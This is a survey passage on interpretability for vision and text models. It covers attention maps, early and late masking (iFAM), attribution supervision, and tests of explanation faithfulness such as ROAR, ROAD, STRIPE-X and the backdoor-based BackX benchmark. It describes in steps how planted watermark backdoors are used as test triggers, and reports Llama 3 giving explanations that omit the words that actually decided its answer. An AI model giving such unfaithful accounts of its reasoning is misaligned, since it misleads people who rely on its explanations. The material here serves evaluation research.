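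Gradients can address both problems. In *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020), Chefer, Gur and Wolf replace each attention matrix with

Ā_l = I + average over heads of (∇A_l ⊙ R_l)⁺

where ∇A_l is the gradient of the chosen class score with respect to the attention weights, R_l is the relevance that an LRP-style backward pass assigns to them, and the plus sign removes negative values. Multiplying these matrices across the layers gives the final map. An attention weight now counts only if increasing it would raise the score for the class. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026) reports that the method did better than attention alone on image and text models, at the cost of careful bookkeeping inside the network.

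In *Feature-level Interaction Explanations in Multimodal Transformers*, Kim, Babiker and colleagues (2026) compared rollout, a gradient-weighted version and Integrated Gradients on models that combine two inputs, such as a film poster and a plot summary. They set the top 5% to 30% of features to zero and measured how far performance fell. The gradient-weighted version caused the largest drop. But it had an advantage over plain rollout because it used the score of the correct class, and removing evidence for that class is an efficient way to cause errors. Repeating the comparison with the predicted class would be fairer.

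### Early and late masking

Better maps don't stop a network from using the rest of the image. To do that, the mask has to be part of the calculation, and Aniraj and colleagues show how much depends on where it is applied. Let S be a selector that computes a mask, F a network that computes features, and g the final classifier. Late masking computes features from the whole image and then multiplies them by the mask:

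y = g(S(x) ⊙ F(x))

Early masking gives the mask to the feature network, which then processes only the visible tokens:

y = g(F(x, s)), with s = S(x) and every entry of s equal to 0 or 1

Suppose a bird patch has the value 1, a lake patch has the value 5, and one layer of attention gives the bird token 80% of its own value and 20% of the lake's. The bird token becomes 1.8. A late mask hides the lake token but leaves the bird token at 1.8, and if we replace the lake with a patch of value 0, the bird token changes to 0.8. With an early mask, the bird token is 1 whether the lake patch has the value 5 or 0.

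The clearest evidence comes from applying the same kind of mask in both places. A separate model, trained on bird outlines, supplied the masks for a task with 200 species. The test images had either their original backgrounds or, in a set called Waterbird200, misleading ones.

| Model | Original backgrounds | Misleading backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Segmentation mask, early | 91.4% | 88.8% |
| Segmentation mask, late | 90.7% | 74.8% |
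| No mask, pretrained network frozen | 89.2% | 76.6% |
| No mask, pretrained network fine-tuned | 91.6% | 68.4% |

The two kinds of masking differ by 14 points on images with misleading backgrounds, where the late mask does slightly worse than the frozen network with no mask. On ordinary photographs they differ by less than a point, so testing only on those would hide the effect of the mask's position.

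### iFAM: discovering parts, then hiding the rest

Outlining objects takes a lot of work, so Aniraj and colleagues train their selector from class labels alone. Their system, iFAM ("inherently faithful attention maps"), uses two vision transformers that both start from the pretrained network DINOv2.

The first stage divides the image into K foreground parts and a background. Each part has a prototype, a learned vector shared across all images and classes, so one part might be the head of any bird. Additional losses shape the parts and push the prototypes to differ. One loss assumes that the background lies mostly near the edges. The researchers switched it off for chest X-rays, where the assumption may not hold.

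The system then assigns each token to a single part and merges the foreground parts into a hard mask. To keep a usable gradient, training uses the hard mask in the forward pass and the soft part scores in the backward pass. This lets the second stage's classification loss adjust the first stage.

The second stage enforces the mask inside every attention layer:

attention = softmax(QKᵀ/√d + M) · V

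Q, K and V contain the queries, keys and values of all the tokens. M_ij is minus infinity if token i or token j is hidden, and 0 otherwise. Since the exponential of minus infinity is zero, hidden tokens get a weight of zero. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 3 normally produce weights of about 0.24, 0.09 and 0.67. Hiding the third token changes them to about 0.73, 0.27 and 0. Setting the third score to zero instead would still give that token a weight of about 0.09.

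Aniraj and colleagues mostly report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the combination of class and background that is hardest given the training data. On Waterbirds, iFAM reached 97.0%, almost the same as the 97.2% with hand-drawn masks. But fine-tuning DINOv2 without any mask gave 95.8%, so most of the advantage over older methods came from the pretrained network.

Masking made a much larger difference on MetaShift, where the task is to tell cats from dogs. In the training photographs, most dogs are outdoors and most cats are indoors, but all the test photographs were taken indoors. Worst-group accuracy rose from 76.8% with fine-tuning to 88.6% with iFAM. On Waterbird200, iFAM scored about 86%, close to the 88.8% reached with early segmentation masks.

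ImageNet-9 tests how much a model relies on backgrounds by pasting objects from nine broad classes onto other scenes. The background gap is the model's accuracy with scenes from the same class minus its accuracy with random scenes. The gap was 2.4 points for iFAM (93.5% against 91.1%) and 6.0 points for DINOv2 without a mask.

The ablations, all with K = 4 except where noted, show which parts of the design matter:

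| Version | Species, original backgrounds | Species, misleading backgrounds | MetaShift, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full iFAM | 90.1% | 86.1% | 88.6% |
| No second stage | 89.1% | 76.0% | 75.5% |
| Soft masks | 90.6% | 85.7% | 86.3% |
| One part, no part-shaping losses | 90.3% | 80.2% | 79.1% |
| No classification loss in first stage | 88.9% | 85.0% | 82.3% |
| Second stage frozen | 89.1% | 83.7% | 85.0% |

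Without the second stage, the system is an ordinary late-masking model and loses 10 to 13 points on the two harder tests. Losing a second trainable network could explain some of this drop, but the version with a frozen second stage keeps most of the advantage, which suggests that early masking is the main reason.

Soft masks score only 0.4 points lower than hard masks on misleading backgrounds and 2.3 points lower on MetaShift. Aniraj and colleagues conclude that strict removal is necessary, but judging by these figures, applying the mask early seems to matter much more than making it hard. The version without part-shaping losses resembles the selectors and predictors described earlier. Its poor results could mean that the selector kept misleading background or encoded the class, but this version also has one part instead of four, so removing the losses may not explain the whole difference.

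### Correcting the mask by hand

Each part represents roughly the same thing in every image, so a user can switch off one that looks wrong. With eight parts on MetaShift, one consistently covered indoor objects, which are associated with cats in the training data. Removing it raised worst-group accuracy from 78.8% to 81.7%. Removing any other part had no effect or made the result worse.

A second intervention hides individual tokens that fit their part badly, which are those farther from the part's prototype than a threshold that 99% of the training tokens stayed within. Using both interventions raised the MetaShift result to 83.0%, still well below the 88.6% for four parts without any intervention, so here the corrections only partly made up for a poor choice of K.

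The two interventions also helped on chest X-rays, where the task is to detect a collapsed lung and a model can guess the answer from drainage tubes. The scores are areas under the ROC curve (AUC), where guessing gives 50%. In the hardest group, late masking scored 48.1%, iFAM 65.9%, and iFAM with both interventions 69.0%. Bounding boxes drawn by people gave 72.0%. The interventions improved late masking by only 0.1 points, as we might expect if the features it kept already contained information from the parts it removed.

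### What the mask guarantees

Early masking guarantees only that the second stage gives exactly the same prediction for two images with the same visible tokens and the same mask, whatever the hidden tokens contain. Hidden tokens can affect the second stage's output only through their effect on the mask.

However, the first stage processed the whole image, so changing the background can change which tokens are visible and therefore the prediction. As with other jointly trained selectors, the positions of the visible tokens could also encode the class. The part-shaping losses make arbitrary patterns less likely, but a sensible-looking region could still encode the class through its shape or position. A patch at the edge of the bird also includes some of the lake.

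Still, the results suggest that most of iFAM's accuracy doesn't come from the selector passing a code for the class to the second stage. A selector can only encode class information that it has extracted itself, and on Waterbird200 the first-stage design was 76.0% accurate on its own, while the complete system reached 86.1%. Joint training might have made the first stage better at recognising species, but the simpler explanation for the extra ten points is that the second stage classified the visible bird.

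The second pass also adds computation. Aniraj and colleagues estimate that an image whose foreground covers 30% of the tokens would need 22.8 billion operations instead of 17.5 billion, if the software skips the hidden tokens.

### Supervising where a network looks

Instead of hiding the background, one can penalise a network during training for relying on it. Hundal, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *CAMAL*, do this with segmentation masks, which many datasets now include. What they call attention is a Grad-CAM map for the correct class, so the method also works on convolutional networks. If α is the map's average value inside the object and β its average value outside, training minimises

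classification loss + λ · (β − α)

Grad-CAM normally needs a separate backward pass for each image. Hundal and colleagues instead add up the correct-class scores of all images in a batch and calculate a single gradient. This gives the same maps because one image's score doesn't depend on another image's features.

Six networks were trained on breast ultrasound scans and images of pets and flowers. The overlap between the map and the object, measured as their shared area divided by their combined area, ranged from 34% to 81%. It ranged from 2% to 13% when the training targets came from CLIP, a model that matches images to text and locates objects only roughly. Blanking out pixels in the order given by the map also lowered the network's confidence faster than it did for the networks trained with CLIP, and the area under the confidence curve was 39% smaller.

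The benefit of the better maps is less clear from the accuracy results. CAMAL had higher average accuracy than ordinary training in 16 of 18 comparisons, for example 83.8% against 71.9% for one network on the ultrasound scans. But it beat training with CLIP in only nine of 18, even though the CLIP-trained maps mostly missed the objects. Supervision may therefore improve accuracy for some reason other than making the network use the right part of the image. Hundal and colleagues likewise conclude that the main benefit is better maps.

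The network also still processes the whole image, so the background can affect the features inside the object, as it can with a late mask. In four video-game environments, the method made the maps cover the relevant objects better, but the improvement in scores wasn't statistically significant.

### Inhibited self-attention

Another approach changes the attention formula. van der Wal, Strisciuglio and Azzopardi (2026), in *Inhibited Self-Attention*, subtract a second set of weights that is largest where the ordinary weights are smallest:

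ã_ij = max(softmax(score_ij) − α · softmin(score_ij), ε)

Softmin is softmax applied to the negative scores, α is a learned strength that starts at 1, and ε is a tiny positive number. The layer then rescales each row so that its weights add up to 1. For scores of 1, 0.5 and −1, softmax gives about 0.57, 0.35 and 0.08, and softmin gives 0.10, 0.16 and 0.74. With α = 1, the final weights are 0.72, 0.28 and practically zero.

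Each softmin weight is proportional to 1 divided by the corresponding softmax weight, so the paper's claim that the formula recovers information from negative scores that softmax discards isn't quite right. Adding 10 to every score would make them all positive without changing either set of weights. The formula sharpens the contrast between tokens and removes the weakest ones, but it uses no additional information.

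On ImageNet, the inhibited model's accuracy was 79.0%, compared with 78.9% for a standard vision transformer, but the share of relevance on the object was more than 25 percentage points higher among the most strongly highlighted locations in its maps. On Waterbirds, accuracy in the worst group rose from 81.6% to 83.8%. In object detection, moving the objects onto unusual backgrounds lowered the standard model's score from 38.2 to 37.5, while the inhibited model stayed at 38.6. These gains in robustness are real but small, much smaller than the change in the maps would suggest. Removing a weak link in one layer doesn't prevent the same background information from arriving through another token.

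### Masked attention for game-playing agents

*Sparse Masked Attention Policies for Reliable Generalization* (Horsch, Engwegen et al., 2026) addresses these indirect routes in reinforcement learning. A policy, the network that chooses an agent's actions, often does well on the levels it trained on and badly on new ones. Masking irrelevant parts of the screen should help, but the network that makes the mask can also fail on a new level, because it typically processes the whole screen and any unfamiliar detail could change its output.

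Their method decides separately for each pair of tokens whether one may receive information from the other. In layer l, the link between tokens i and j is open with a probability that depends only on those two tokens:

M_ij = 1 with probability σ(q′_i · k′_j + b), and otherwise 0

Here q′ and k′ are extra queries and keys used only for the mask, σ turns any number into a probability, and b is a constant. The method counts the open paths through all the layers by multiplying the matrices (M + I), to measure how much of the screen can still affect the action. Attention rollout uses the same kind of product, but with attention weights in place of open and closed links. Training pushes the share of open paths towards a target of 5%.

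They trained agents on 200 levels of each of ten video games and tested them on new levels:

| Average score on new levels | Attention | Attention with input mask | Sparse masked attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dodgeball | 3.85 | 4.86 | 10.95 |
| Bigfish | 11.32 | 11.96 | 21.61 |
| Starpilot | 36.69 | 38.43 | 46.38 |
| Maze | 4.88 | 4.49 | 5.41 |

The sparse policy had a higher average score than ordinary attention in all ten games, while the input mask lowered the score in six. The sparse policy's gain was small in the maze game, where the agent needs most of the screen to find its way.

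Horsch and colleagues attribute the improvement to better generalisation, but much of it seems to come from learning the games better, since the sparse policies also scored much higher on the training levels. In Dodgeball, the training score rose from 5.33 to 13.24, and the gap between training and new levels widened from about 1.5 to 2.3 points. In the maze game, the training score rose from 5.78 to 9.77, while the score on new levels hardly moved.

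A closed link has the same limitation as iFAM's mask, on a smaller scale. It stops one token's value from reaching another, but whether the link is closed depends on both tokens, so its state can still carry information about the hidden token.

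## Measuring whether an explanation is right

No one can look up which pixels a trained network used for a decision, so every test of an explanation is indirect. Some tests change the pixels the explanation ranks highest and measure how the network responds. Others compare the explanation with an outline of the object, or train the network on data with a planted clue so that researchers know the right answer in advance. An explanation can pass one test and fail another, and in some tests the shape of the mask affects the result as much as the picture's contents do.

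### Adding and removing pixels in order

*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) introduced two tests that are still widely used. Deletion removes pixels from the full image, starting with the highest-ranked, and records the probability of the predicted class along the way. This tests whether the highest-ranked pixels are necessary. Insertion restores pixels to a blurred image in the same order, which tests whether they are sufficient. Each test's score is the area under its probability curve, so a good explanation has a small deletion area and a large insertion area.

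Suppose a network gives "waterbird" a probability of 0.9 when the mallard's bill or feet are visible, 0.4 when the lake is visible but the bill and feet are not, and 0.1 otherwise. One map ranks the bill first, then the feet, the lake and the sky. A second map swaps the feet and the lake.

| Regions added or removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion, first map | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.80 |
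| Insertion, second map | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.80 |
| Deletion, first map | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.48 |
| Deletion, second map | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.60 |

Insertion can't distinguish the maps, because the bill alone is enough for a probability of 0.9. The first map does better on deletion because it removes both the bill and the feet before anything else.

The curves also depend on what replaces the missing pixels. An oval region inserted on a plain background might look like a balloon to the classifier, so Petsiuk and colleagues use a blurred picture for insertion, which raised the scores of every method. For deletion they use a constant colour, because a classifier can often infer what a small blurred region contains from its surroundings. But Jain and colleagues found, using black squares, that a constant colour also disrupts the network. A map can therefore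 get a good deletion score partly because the holes fall where they disrupt the network most.

Smooth maps tend to do better on insertion and sharp ones on deletion. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) shows this for a single method, which scored best on insertion with a coarse grid and best on deletion with a fine one. RISE, Petsiuk and colleagues' own attribution method, produces smooth maps by averaging many random masks, each weighted by the class probability the model gives the masked image. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) compared methods on ImageNet. RISE had the best insertion area, 0.50, while DeepLIFT and LRP's epsilon rule both scored 0.28. DeepLIFT and the epsilon rule tied for the best deletion area, 0.014, compared with 0.044 for RISE.

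### Removing pixels and training again

A network may fail on an altered image because the information it needs is gone or because it was not trained on such images. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much the second reason matters. Their ResNet-50 was 76.68% accurate on ImageNet. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. New networks trained on images altered this way reached 63.53%, so most of the drop came from the first network's lack of training on such images.

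The Remove and Retrain (ROAR) test replaces the pixels that an explanation ranks highest in every training and test image with the average colour, then trains five networks from scratch. A good ranking should lower their accuracy more than random removal does. The gradient, Guided Backpropagation and Integrated Gradients did no better than random removal. Two methods that combine the attribution maps of 15 noisy copies of an image did much better. One averages the squared maps, and the other calculates the variance across the maps.

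Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that ROAR tests new networks instead of the one the map explains. ROAR can also miss redundant features, since accuracy may not fall until every copy of the same information is gone. On CIFAR-10, *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) found that removing pixels selected by Integrated Gradients or Guided Backpropagation did not lower accuracy until 70% of the image's pixels were gone. Removing pixels selected by other methods did lower accuracy, so redundancy can't fully explain the result.

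The shape of the removed area also affects the ROAR score. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) removed half of each picture in a dataset of 200 bird species without using a network to choose the pixels. Accuracy after retraining was 71.0% when they removed scattered pixels and 28.2% when they removed a single rectangle. Under ROAR, the random rectangle would therefore count as a far better explanation than the random pixels.

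Song and colleagues then blurred the maps of several attribution methods and simple baselines. Blurring improved the average ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons, even though it can't add information about the network, by the same data processing inequality that limits class-independent masks. Even without blurring, a linear fit between a map's total variation and the retrained accuracy accounted for 82% to 95% of the differences between methods. A better score after blurring doesn't prove that ROAR is wrong, because blurring can also improve a ranking by removing noise. The random rectangle is stronger evidence against ROAR, since its position doesn't depend on what the network learned.

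### When the hole gives the answer away

Srinivas and Fleuret noted in 2019 that a retrained network could use the positions of the missing pixels as a cue. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) describes this effect with an exact identity based on mutual information. I(C; z) is the average number of bits that z provides about the class C, and I(C; z | M) is the number that z adds once M is known.

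Let M be the mask that marks the removed pixels and z the picture after filling them in. We can count the information in both together by starting with the mask or with the picture:

I(C; z, M) = I(C; M) + I(C; z | M)

I(C; z, M) = I(C; z) + I(C; M | z)

The left sides are the same, so the right sides must be equal, which gives

I(C; z) = I(C; z | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | z)

The left side limits how accurate a retrained network can be, so Rong and colleagues treat it as the outcome of the test. The first term on the right is the feature information, which the test is supposed to measure, and the second is the mask information. The last term, which they call the mitigator, is the information the mask would add to what is already in the filled picture. If the hole is plainly visible, the picture already reveals the mask, so the mitigator is zero and all the mask information counts towards the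 outcome.

Their example is a classifier that decides whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. A good attribution method marks the object, and ROAR replaces it with a flat-coloured patch. If both sides are equally common, the class carries one bit of information. The rest of the picture adds nothing once we know the mask, so the feature information is 0. The mask information is 1 because the patch is always on the object's side, and the mitigator is 0. The outcome is 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 bit, so a retrained network can classify every picture perfectly from the position of the patch, and ROAR gives the correct explanation the worst possible score. If the patch were impossible to detect, the mitigator would be 1 and the outcome would be the correct value, 0.

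When the test removes the least important pixels first, leakage instead improves a method's score, because high accuracy then counts in its favour. Rong and colleagues compared Integrated Gradients with three variants that combine the maps from noisy copies of the image. When they replaced the removed pixels with a constant value, the SmoothGrad variant ranked worst in the test that removed the most important pixels first and best in the test that removed the least important first.

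They also trained a ResNet-18 on the masks alone, without any pixel values. With masks from the most revealing method, it classified almost 80% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 85% for a network given the full images. Lee and Chang's soft masks can carry more detail than these hard ones, so they may have given the student networks an even stronger cue to the image's class.

### Filling the hole so that it doesn't show

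Rong and colleagues' remedy is noisy linear imputation, which estimates each missing pixel as a weighted average of its eight neighbours. The four direct neighbours have a weight of 1/6 each and the four diagonal ones 1/12 each. If the direct neighbours are all 0.6 and the diagonal ones all 0.3, the missing pixel becomes 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5. When neighbouring pixels are also missing, the method solves the equations for all of them together. It then adds a little random noise, because a network could otherwise learn to recognise pixels that are exact averages.

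A small network trained to spot filled pixels made almost no mistakes with a constant fill but many more with the new fill. The new fill also made different versions of the test agree much more closely. The table gives the rank correlations between these versions' results for eight attribution methods, where 1 means that two versions rank the methods identically.

| Versions compared | Constant fill | Noisy linear fill |
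|---|---|---|
| Most against least important first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Most against least important first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| With against without retraining, most important first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With against without retraining, least important first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

Since retraining now makes little difference to the ranking, Rong and colleagues leave it out and call the result Remove and Debias (ROAD). Testing one method took 33 seconds with ROAD, about 99% less than the 3,903 seconds it took with ROAR.

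Agreement between versions is good evidence that the constant fill was distorting the rankings, but all the versions could still share a bias. Song and colleagues found that blurring a map improved its average ROAD result in 78 of 81 comparisons, slightly more often than with ROAR. A large hole would also become an unusually smooth patch, which a network could probably detect. ROAD doesn't retrain the network, so the network can't learn what such patches mean, but a familiar outline could still affect the prediction, as it did with the hidden sunglasses.

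### A definition of encoding

Rong and colleagues' identity concerns the information left in a picture after removal. Puli and colleagues ask whether the features an explanation shows predict the label through their values or through the fact that the method selected them.

Let v be a set of features and a their values. The indicator E_v is 1 if the explanation shows exactly that set and 0 if it doesn't. An explanation encodes if, for some selections that occur with positive probability, the label depends on E_v even when we know the values:

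P(y | x_v = a, E_v = 1) ≠ P(y | x_v = a)

Puli and colleagues illustrate the idea with a method that shows a patient's height when pneumonia is likely and their hair colour when a cold is likely. The choice of value reveals the likely diagnosis, even though neither value has much to do with it.

A second example has three features, x₁, x₂ and x₃, each a fair coin toss. With probability 0.9, the label copies x₁ if x₃ is 1 and x₂ if x₃ is 0. An explanation shows x₁ when x₃ is 1 and x₂ when x₃ is 0, but never shows x₃. Suppose it shows that x₁ = 1. The value alone gives label 1 a probability of 0.7, the average of 0.9 and 0.5. But the choice of x₁ reveals that x₃ is 1, which raises the probability to 0.9. The explanation therefore encodes, and the feature it omits, x₃, is a control flow feature like troponin in the earlier medical example.

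ROAR gives this explanation a perfect score. When x₃ is 1 and ROAR removes x₁, the remaining features contain no information about the label. The FRESH test, as Puli and colleagues describe it, also predicts from the remaining features, but it deletes the selected ones instead of masking them. It gives the same perfect score. Training a new classifier on the selected feature wouldn't expose the problem either. The classifier would learn which rule applied from which feature was selected, so it would be right 90% of the time, as often as with the full input.

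EVAL-X, the evaluator trained on random masks, ignores the choice and uses only the values. Its score here is the average log-likelihood of the correct label. For the coin example, a perfectly trained EVAL-X would give these scores:

| Features shown | Encodes? | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₃ and the feature the label copies | No | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| Only the feature the label copies | Yes | −0.44 | −2.48 |
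| Always x₃ | No | −0.69 | −0.69 |

An explanation that doesn't encode gets the best EVAL-X score, as Puli and colleagues proved it must. But if explanations can show only one feature, the one that encodes scores higher than the one that always shows x₃, which doesn't encode. Puli and colleagues therefore call EVAL-X a weak detector. A strong detector would rank every explanation that doesn't encode above every one that does.

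*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023) found that explanations that encode can even get the best possible EVAL-X scores. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the paper uses accuracy and a related ranking measure, while the theorem is about log-probabilities. In the coin example, EVAL-X predicts whatever value the explanation shows, so the explanation that encodes is 90% accurate. That is the highest accuracy possible, although its log-probability score is second best.

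### STRIPE-X

STRIPE-X, Puli and colleagues' own score, subtracts a penalty for encoding:

STRIPE-X = EVAL-X − α · average of I(E_v; y | x_v = a)

The penalty measures how much the choice of features reveals about the label beyond their values, and it is zero only if the explanation doesn't encode. It is about 0.10 for the second row of the table. Puli and colleagues set α to 20. An explanation that doesn't encode never scores worse than showing no features, which scores −0.69 when two labels are equally common. With perfect estimates, a score below that of showing no features therefore indicates encoding.

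They prove that for any explanation that encodes, a large enough α lowers its score below that of every explanation that doesn't. But the weaker the encoding, the larger α has to be, so no single value works for every case. They set α to 20 because that value separated the examples they already understood. A large α also magnifies errors in the estimated penalty.

One of their experiments used pictures made of four patches. A colour patch determined whether the label came from the top or the bottom animal. When REAL-X could show only one patch, it always showed the animal that determined the label and never the colour. Its STRIPE-X score correctly indicated encoding. In Jethani and colleagues' experiments, where REAL-X could select more than one feature, it had found the control feature every time. Training on random masks therefore doesn't prevent encoding when the limit on features is too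 tight.

Puli and colleagues also tested explanations written by a language model, Llama 3. Each text used one adjective for the writer's day and another for a film, then ended with either "that is it" or an instruction to swap the two adjectives. They asked the model to classify the opinion of the film and to select all the words it had used to do so. For more than 70% of the texts, it selected the adjective that described the film but left out the final sentence, which determined which adjective applied to the film. Changing the final sentence often changed the selected adjective, so the omitted words must have influenced the explanation. The STRIPE-X score was −2.78, far below the threshold of −0.69. This is convincing for these texts, but the experiment covers only one model, one prompt and one artificial kind of review.

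### Comparing a map with an object's outline

Localisation tests check whether a map marks the object that a person would point to. In the pointing game, a map scores a hit if its highest value falls inside a box drawn around the object. Hundal and colleagues used a stricter test, intersection over union, which divides the area shared by the marked region and the object by their combined area. Neither test alters the picture, so both avoid the problems caused by removing or filling in parts of it.

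However, localisation tests assume that the network uses the object. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of a network that recognises a car partly by the road beneath it. A map that correctly marks the road loses points. Sarpong and Commey criticise localisation for confusing plausibility (agreement with people) with faithfulness to the network. A high score can also be easy to get, because photographers tend to put the subject in the middle. In the earlier test with GoogLeNet, drawing a box in the centre of every image located the object in more than half of them.

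### Planting the answer

Researchers can avoid guessing what a network uses by training it on data with only one useful clue. Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, gave sentences from film reviews random labels, so the original words no longer predicted the label. They then added a word that matched the new label, such as "excellent" or "awful", and trained a model on the result. LIME and removing one word at a time always ranked the added word first, while Integrated Gradients did so 82% of the time.

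The same methods did much worse when the clue was a whole sentence or a set of small substitutions throughout the text. At best, 72% of the top-ranked words belonged to the clue when it was an added sentence, and 65% when it was a set of substitutions. But these figures may understate the methods' quality. If a model detects "Not worth the money!" from the word "worth" alone, a faithful map should leave out the other three words.

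*Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods* applies the idea to images. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, call their test BackX. It has five steps:

1. They add a trigger, such as a faint watermark, to some training images and change their labels to a target class. The trained network then has a backdoor, which means that it assigns pictures with the trigger to the target class.
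2. The network classifies test images that contain the trigger.
3. An attribution method explains the target class for each image.
4. They replace the highest-ranked pixels with the same pixels from the clean version of the image.
5. They measure how often the network still predicts the target class, and how much of the trigger the method found.

If a trigger covers 100 pixels and the replaced area includes 70 of them, the trigger recall is 70%. Yang and colleagues also check whether the original class's score recovers as the target class's score falls, because a mask could work like an adversarial attack and suppress the target class without restoring the original one.

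BackX never blanks out pixels, and it tests the same network that produced the explanations. Yang and colleagues say a good test must leave the network unchanged, keep the inputs familiar, provide a known answer and respond to small differences between maps. On these four requirements, they give BackX 3.5 out of 4 and other kinds of test between 2 and 3. ROAR breaks the first requirement because it retrains the network, and deletion breaks the second because it blanks out pixels.

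The network may not use every pixel of the trigger, so the known answer is uncertain. If the network responds to only 60 of the trigger's 100 pixels, a perfect explanation could have a recall of just 60%. Yang and colleagues try to make the prediction depend entirely on the trigger, but it may still not depend on every part of the trigger. Backdoors are also unusually simple clues, so a method that finds a watermark won't necessarily identify the combination of shapes and textures a network uses to recognise a mallard.

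### Optimising the test itself

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being useful once people try to optimise it. Hsia and colleagues show how this can happen with two common tests for text, both scored so that higher is better. Comprehensiveness is the drop in a model's confidence when the highlighted words are removed, and their version of sufficiency is the change in confidence when only those words remain.

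Changing the model can raise an explanation's score even when the explanation stays the same. In one test, a detector sorted texts into those that were complete, those reduced to the highlighted words, and those with the highlighted words removed. Complete texts went to the original model. For the other two groups, the new model assigned the predicted class full confidence if only the highlighted words remained and zero confidence if they were missing. For attention-based explanations of film reviews, this raised comprehensiveness from 0.18 to 0.89, while the model's F1 score on complete reviews stayed the same. Even randomly chosen words scored 0.65 with the new model, compared with 0.38 for LIME, the highest-scoring method with the original model.

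No ordinary model contains such a detector, and the scores correctly describe how the altered model treats incomplete texts. But the experiment shows that this treatment can be unrelated to how a model classifies complete texts, so a high score is weak evidence about the complete texts people care about.

Zhou and Shah instead treat a test as a definition of importance and search for the ranking of words that scores best on it. Their beam search tries each word in first place and keeps the 100 best options. It then tries every remaining word in second place, and continues until it has ranked them all. On short film reviews, it reached a comprehensiveness of 0.740, compared with 0.682 for LIME, and took slightly less time. The gap in confidence when only the top words remained was also smaller, at 0.020 compared with 0.033.

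The search's rankings mostly did well on other tests too, which suggests that the search had not merely exploited these two. The prediction changed after removing 25.2% of the words in the search's order, compared with 28.1% in LIME's. The search also found every planted word, although it was slightly behind the best method on the planted substitutions. On one further test, random rankings scored higher than all the real methods, which Zhou and Shah attribute to a flaw in that test.

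They argue that anyone who accepts comprehensiveness and sufficiency as measures of quality has no reason to prefer LIME to the search. This is hard to dispute, but it leaves open whether the two tests are good measures. The search and the tests both run the model on sentences with missing words, so any distortion those gaps cause affects both the explanation and its score. Masked input accuracy has a similar weakness, because a mask can raise the score directly by pushing the network towards the correct label. Planted clues are harder to exploit because the explanation method has no access to the answer.

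### Why the tests rank methods differently

Many disagreements would remain even if every test worked perfectly, because the tests measure different things. Suppose a network classifies the mallard entirely by the lake. One map marks the lake and another marks the bird.

| Test | Lake map | Bird map |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness: remove the marked pixels | Prediction changes | Prediction stays the same |
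| Localisation: compare with the bird's outline | Fails | Passes |
| Accuracy: keep only the marked pixels | High | Low |
| Robustness: train a new network on masked pictures, then move the bird onto land | Fails | Can pass |

The lake map correctly explains this network, although the bird map would be a better filter for the next one. In the last test, we assume that each mask still marks the same kind of region, so the lake map marks the background when the bird is on land.

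Real experiments show the same conflict. Aniraj and colleagues found that the choice between early and late masking made a large difference only on misleading backgrounds. Hundal and colleagues found that better-placed maps did not consistently improve accuracy over badly placed ones. Therefore, neither accuracy on ordinary images nor a well-placed map reliably predicts how a network will cope with a new background.

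### Current practice

Recent papers usually use tests that match their purpose. Those that propose a new classifier, such as the one by Aniraj and colleagues, mostly report accuracy. Formby and colleagues also report an insertion score, but they trained their classifier together with the masks, so it may have learned to use the outline of the inserted pixels.

Papers on attribution now often combine several tests. Kim and colleagues, who developed the coarse-to-fine method Spectral Integrated Gradients, report scores for insertion, deletion, ROAR, ROAD and localisation. They also report the insertion area minus the deletion area, which is meant to cancel biases that the two share. They compared ten methods on every pairing of three datasets with three networks, and the table shows how often each method came first in these nine comparisons. Blur Integrated Gradients starts from a blurred picture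 and gradually sharpens it, and SAMP searches for a path that concentrates the attributions on a few features.

| Method | Insertion | Deletion | Insertion minus deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral Integrated Gradients | 6 | 3 | 7 |
| Blur Integrated Gradients | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| SAMP | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| All others | 2 | 0 | 0 |

For a ResNet-18 on pictures of pets, the best method depended on the measure. Spectral Integrated Gradients was best on insertion by only 0.001, SAMP was best on deletion, and Blur Integrated Gradients had the largest difference between the two scores. A paper that reported only one of these measures could have presented any of the three methods as the best, depending on which measure it chose.

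Sarpong and Commey cite an earlier finding that popular measures of faithfulness correlate only weakly with each other, and recommend using several kinds of measure and reporting where they disagree. But using more tests doesn't help if they share a bias. Spectral Integrated Gradients did best on ROAR and on all three networks in the ROAD test, but it also produces smoother maps, which both tests tend to favour. Song and colleagues recommend reporting each map's total variation with its score. Blurring all the maps to the same smoothness before testing would show more directly how much of the method's lead remains.
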